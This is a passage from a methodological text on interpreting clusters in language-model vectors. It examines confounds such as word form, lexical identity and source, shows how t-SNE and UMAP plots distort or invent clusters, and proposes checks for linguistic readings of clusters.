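On the original text, the clusters followed form more closely than sense at every layer. Neither chance nor sense explains how closely they followed form. Random clusters had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of about 0 with form. The annotated senses had an ARI of only 0.017 with form in English and 0.036 in German, so clusters that followed sense would hardly have followed form.

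Lemmatising removed most of the effect of form, but the clusters still matched sense only weakly, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) below 0.17. Laicher and colleagues remark that high ARI scores are hard to reach, but the same algorithm reached 0.907 for form on these vectors.

German spelling also changed between the two periods. *Ackergerät* (farm equipment) was often spelled *Ackergeräth* in the older texts, so clusters based on spelling differ between the periods, which can look like a change of meaning. Lemmatising the word raised the correlation between predicted and annotated change from 0.123 to 0.624 in German at layer 12, but the ARI with sense rose only from 0.119 to 0.161. In English the correlation fell from 0.205 to 0.168. Better predictions of change are therefore weak evidence that the clusters match senses.

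The original clusters are weak evidence that BERT organises nouns by grammatical number, because *plane* and *planes* differ in spelling as well as number. Spelling alone separated the occurrences of *Ackergeräth*, which counts against the grammatical reading. Words such as *sheep*, which have the same form in the singular and plural, would test number more cleanly.

### Position, source and formatting

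Laicher and colleagues tested three other explanations in the same way. Whether the word was near the start or end of its sentence had almost no effect, with an ARI of 0.012 or less at layer 12. The number of proper names in the sentence reached 0.025 in English, barely above the 0.019 for the annotated senses. The period a sentence came from mattered more. In German, the ARI for period was 0.110 at layer 12, nearly as high as the 0.119 for sense, but the annotated senses themselves had an ARI of 0.083 with period. In English, the ARI for period was 0.078, compared with 0.018 for the annotated senses.

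Sentence vectors can cluster by the source of the text, for reasons that have little to do with language. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. Each collection formed a cluster in a two-dimensional plot of the sentence vectors, and a linear classifier could tell most of the collections apart. Someone who mixed the four collections and found a cluster of questions could easily attribute it to grammar, when Quora's topics and style might explain it equally well.

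In the Quora data, the three sentences with the largest average distance from all the others contained doubled quotation marks, as in *""skins""*. Some file formats store a quotation mark inside a field this way, so the doubling is probably left over from the file. The sentences were questions about a rap lyric, songs and a television series. An analyst who found them together might name the group "popular culture" without noticing the punctuation. Removing the doubled marks and recomputing the vectors would show whether the topic or the punctuation set these sentences apart.

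### The noun share that words alone predict

For parts of speech, the most important rival explanation is the lexical identity confound. Suppose a cluster has 100 tokens, 80 of them nouns, in a corpus where 30% of tokens are nouns. To find out how much of the excess comes from the choice of words, one can look up how often each word is a noun elsewhere in the corpus:

| Word | Tokens in the cluster | Noun share elsewhere | Expected nouns | Actual nouns |
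|---|---|---|---|---|
| *barn* | 30 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| *roof* | 20 | 95% | 19 | 19 |
| *love* | 20 | 50% | 10 | 15 |
| *cut* | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| *close* | 10 | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 66 | 80 |

A random sample of 100 tokens would contain about 30 nouns, but these five words alone lead us to expect 66. Word identity therefore accounts for 36 of the 50 extra nouns. The other 14 come from occurrences of *love*, *cut* and *close* that are nouns more often than usual. If occurrences are independent, the standard deviation of the expected total is

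√(20 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 3.3

so 14 is more than four standard deviations. The cluster does favour nouns in a way that depends on context, but the evidence comes from ambiguous words, and the 50 tokens of *barn* and *roof* add nothing to it.

This control can also be too strict. It takes the cluster's vocabulary as given, but the model may have placed *barn* near *roof* partly because both are nouns. A separate test counts each word once and compares the share of nouns in the cluster with the share in random groups of words. That test needs a control for topic, because *barn* and *roof* are also both about buildings.

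### How t-SNE and UMAP draw clusters

Many claims about clusters rest on two-dimensional plots. The most popular methods for drawing them are t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018). Both are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, but they preserve larger distances less accurately.

For every pair of points, t-SNE first computes how likely point i would be to choose point j as a neighbour:

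p(j | i) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²) / sum over all k ≠ i of exp(−|x_i − x_k|² / 2σ_i²)

It chooses the width σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, called the perplexity. The method averages p(j | i) and p(i | j) and divides by the number of points, which gives a table P that sums to 1. A second table, Q, describes the points' positions y on the page, with each entry proportional to 1/(1 + |y_i − y_j|²). The algorithm then moves the points to reduce

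sum over all pairs of P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

A pair with a large P and a small Q adds a lot to this sum, so the algorithm keeps neighbours together. For a distant pair, P is almost 0 and its term is too, wherever the points are placed, so the distance between two clusters has little effect on the result.

UMAP uses the same general approach. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review, describes both methods as systems in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel one another. UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters tighter. Tighter clusters in a UMAP plot are therefore not evidence of tighter clusters in the data.

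Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, show how much t-SNE's settings can change a plot. They drew 500 points from a single normal distribution in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed dramatic clusters, and at 30 the points were spread almost evenly. In another example, a cluster ten times as wide as its neighbour appeared about the same size, because t-SNE sets a separate width σ_i for each point, which expands dense regions and contracts sparse ones.

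In a third example, one of three clusters was much farther away than the other two were from each other. A perplexity of 50 showed this correctly with 50 points per cluster, but none of the perplexities tested did with 200 points per cluster. *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) argues that t-SNE does capture large-scale structure if the perplexity is large enough. The example doesn't refute this, because its perplexities went up to only 100 for 600 points. But an analyst who doesn't know the true arrangement can't tell from the plot which perplexity is right.

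According to *SQuadMDS* (2022), the overall layout of t-SNE and UMAP plots tends to reflect the initial positions of the points, so two random starts will probably produce different layouts. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters in such plots. If verbs lie between nouns and adjectives in a plot, that order may just reflect the starting positions.

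Repeating the plot is not enough to rule out artefacts. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes 1,000 UMAP runs on points from a normal distribution in three dimensions. The runs were almost identical, and all showed dense and sparse areas that the distribution doesn't have. Every run used the same sample, so each reproduced the same accidents of sampling. Adding noise of 1% or 5% to the data before each run reduced the problem.

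### A proof that t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that strongly and barely separated data can have exactly the same t-SNE plots. They add the same number C to every squared distance, which multiplies the numerator of p(j | i) and each term in its denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). The factor cancels, so P stays the same, and so do the possible plots.

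Suppose the squared distance is 2 between words in the same cluster and 20 between words in different clusters, and let C be 1,000. Bergam and colleagues measure separation by the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is b − a divided by the larger of the two:

| | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
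|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | 0.68 |
| After adding 1,000 | √1,002 ≈ 31.65 | √1,020 ≈ 31.94 | 0.009 |

In the second dataset, words in different clusters are less than 1% farther apart than words in the same cluster, but a t-SNE plot can show the same two tight groups. Giving each word an extra axis of its own can produce such data, because it adds a constant to every squared distance.

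Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so every word keeps its nearest neighbours. Neighbourhood purity is therefore the same in both datasets, and only compactness differs. A t-SNE plot can correctly show a category's effect on neighbourhoods while greatly exaggerating how far apart the categories are. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the same property may help to filter out high-dimensional noise.

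When all distances are nearly equal, even this limited reading becomes unreliable. Bergam and colleagues prove that tiny changes to the distances between such points can produce any plot t-SNE can produce. They demonstrated this with 200 points whose squared distances were all within 1% of one another, and UMAP was similarly unstable on the same points. The changes were deliberate, so the theorem doesn't establish how often plots of ordinary data are misleading, but distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

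Added points can also weaken the clusters in a plot of language-model vectors. Bergam and colleagues plotted RoBERTa vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. When they added 220 artificial points that, like extreme hubs, were close to many articles, the plot's silhouette score for the topics roughly halved.

A plot without clusters doesn't prove that the data has none, either. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show at any perplexity. Plots can suggest a grouping, but purity, silhouette scores and similar measures have to be computed from the original vectors.

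### Grouping built into the vectors

Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings*, made a plot and then took measurements in the original space. They studied static vectors that each represent a word in one grammatical relation, so *bank* as the object of a verb and *bank* as a modifier in *bank account* have separate vectors. They built four sets of vectors from about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, two by counting which words occur together and two by training a small prediction model.

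In a t-SNE plot of about 4,700 vectors and a tree of the relations' centroids, the relations seemed to group by context, meaning the words at the other end of the grammatical link. Relations with mostly noun contexts seemed to form one region, and those with mostly verb contexts another.

To check that individual words were not responsible, the researchers subtracted each word's average vector across its relations and recomputed the centroids. They then correlated the cosine distance between each pair of relations with how much their mixtures of parts of speech differed. Across the four sets, the Spearman correlation was between 0.46 and 0.60 for the parts of speech of the context words, and between −0.13 and −0.09 for those of the represented words.

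The result for context words held for nine vocabulary sizes and in six separate frequency bands, where the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.74. The pattern was weaker for rare items in the count-based sets but stronger for them in one of the trained sets. Frequency therefore affects the strength of the pattern but doesn't explain it. Shuffling the relation labels 10,000 times showed that chance could not account for the correlations.

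These checks rule out a t-SNE artefact, word identity, frequency and chance, but the way the vectors were built can still explain the grouping. A simplified count-based version has one column per context word:

| Vector | *own* | *rob* | *lend* | *account* | *manager* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bank* as subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *bank* as object | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *bank* modifying a noun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

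Subjects and objects usually depend on verbs, so their vectors can share columns, and here their cosine similarity is 0.5. The contexts of *bank* as a modifier are nouns, and its vector shares no columns with the other two, so its similarity to both is 0. The separation is less clean in real data, partly because words such as *file* can be nouns or verbs. But relations with similar kinds of context are bound to have somewhat similar vectors, whatever else the text contains.

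Subtracting each word's average doesn't solve this, because it removes what the three *bank* vectors have in common and keeps the differences between their contexts. It probably also removes most of the information about the word's own part of speech, which makes the comparison between context words and represented words uneven. A better control would replace each context word with a random word of the same part of speech and rebuild the vectors. If the correlations stayed about as high, the context words' parts of speech would be enough to explain them.

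This problem affects comparisons within a single relation less, because all the vectors have the same kind of context. As a modifier of nouns, *bank* had neighbours such as *insurance* and *mortgage*. In phrases of place, time or manner, it was close to *valley* and *estuary*. These contrasts are convincing evidence that the vectors separate some senses, but they don't show how often this happens, because Phan-Tat and colleagues chose the 30 test words by hand.

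### One direction, several meanings

Even a grouping that exists in the original space can be mislabelled. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to interpret individual neurons in BERT's last layer, where a neuron is one of the 768 entries in the vector of the special sentence token. They looked for a pattern shared by the ten sentences with the highest values for a neuron.

The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a collection of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking out or handling objects, such as a document or a business card. Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common.

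Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with randomly chosen neurons, random directions in the space, and random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was:

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

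Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, so a recognisable pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special role. The annotated neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the space. Nearby sentences tend to be similar, and each collection occupies its own region. The top ten sentences from one collection often come from a single neighbourhood, so they share a pattern, but another collection's top ten come from a different neighbourhood. The annotators were describing these neighbourhoods rather than the direction. The difference between the random directions and the random sets is therefore good evidence of local organisation, even though the names given to the directions don't generalise.

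Some directions did have a consistent relation to vocabulary. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% of pairs did. That is far more than chance would produce across four collections, but fewer than a tenth of the regularities found in one collection held in all of them.

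### Naming clusters

People who name clusters can also find patterns in random groups, and they differ in how many they find. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, at least one of two annotators found a pattern in about half of the random sets, and individual annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set of sentences. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators found 87% of BERT clusters meaningful, but such a figure is easier to interpret alongside the same annotators' score for random groups of words.

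A cluster can also be mislabelled because of how its examples are chosen. If 60% of a cluster's tokens are nouns, the ten tokens nearest its centre may all be nouns, and the label "nouns" would not describe the other 40%. Drawing the examples at random from the whole cluster is safer.

Language models now often name the clusters. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* includes a two-dimensional UMAP plot of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, in which an algorithm found clusters and a language model named them. The names therefore describe groups that UMAP may have exaggerated, and the review warns against using these clusters in any further analysis. A model's names also need testing. One can give a name to a second judge, human or machine, and ask which of several new tokens belong to the cluster, using names for random groups as a baseline.

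Searching a long list of categories for the best match creates a further problem. Suppose a cluster contains 20 randomly chosen words, and the list has 200 categories that each cover 10% of the vocabulary. A given category has about a 1.1% chance of covering at least six of the 20 words, three times the expected number. If the categories are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

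1 − (1 − 0.0113)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Nine out of ten random clusters would therefore seem to favour some category. Real categories overlap, which lowers this figure, but the search still needs a matching baseline. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* warns that people interpreting plots face the same multiple-comparisons problem, as well as confirmation bias.

### Checks for a linguistic reading

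A claim that clusters reflect a linguistic category should pass six checks:

| Check | Procedure | The claim is in doubt if |
|---|---|---|
| Rival labels | compute the same score for word form, frequency, position, topic and source | a rival fits as well as the category |
| Shuffled labels | reassign the categories at random and repeat the whole search for a match | shuffled categories often score as high |
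| Untrained model | cluster the vectors of the same model with random weights | the match is as good without training |
| Unseen words | assign occurrences of words left out of the clustering to the nearest cluster | they don't join clusters of their own category |
| Second corpus | repeat the analysis on a different kind of text | the clusters no longer fit the category |
| Original space | measure purity, compactness or connectivity before any projection | the separation appears only in the plot |

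Shuffling labels is a valid way to test whether clusters match a linguistic category only if the labels are shuffled between words. Suppose five nouns and five verbs each occur 100 times, and the occurrences of each word form their own tight group. Clustering puts four nouns and one verb in one cluster, and the other five words in a second. If the experimenter shuffles the 1,000 tags token by token, a split this uneven will practically never occur, so the result looks highly significant. If each word keeps a single tag and the tags are shuffled between the ten words, a split at least this uneven occurs 52 times in 252, or about 21% of the time. The second figure is correct because the sample contains ten independent words, not 1,000. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign random tags by word for a similar reason.

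An untrained model can show how much of the match between clusters and linguistic categories comes from the words and the architecture. But random weights can also change the scale and spread of the vectors, so a fair comparison uses a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as purity or the adjusted Rand index (ARI). For vectors built by counting, which have no training to remove, randomly replacing the context words serves the same purpose.

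Testing on unseen words is the strictest check on the lexical identity confound, but a word's spelling can still reveal its category. A tokenizer may split an unfamiliar noun into pieces that include *-ness* or *-tion*, and the noun's vector may then lie close to those of other nouns with the same ending. The held-out words should therefore include nouns without such endings. Replacing the word with a mask removes the spelling, but the test then measures only what can be inferred from the context.
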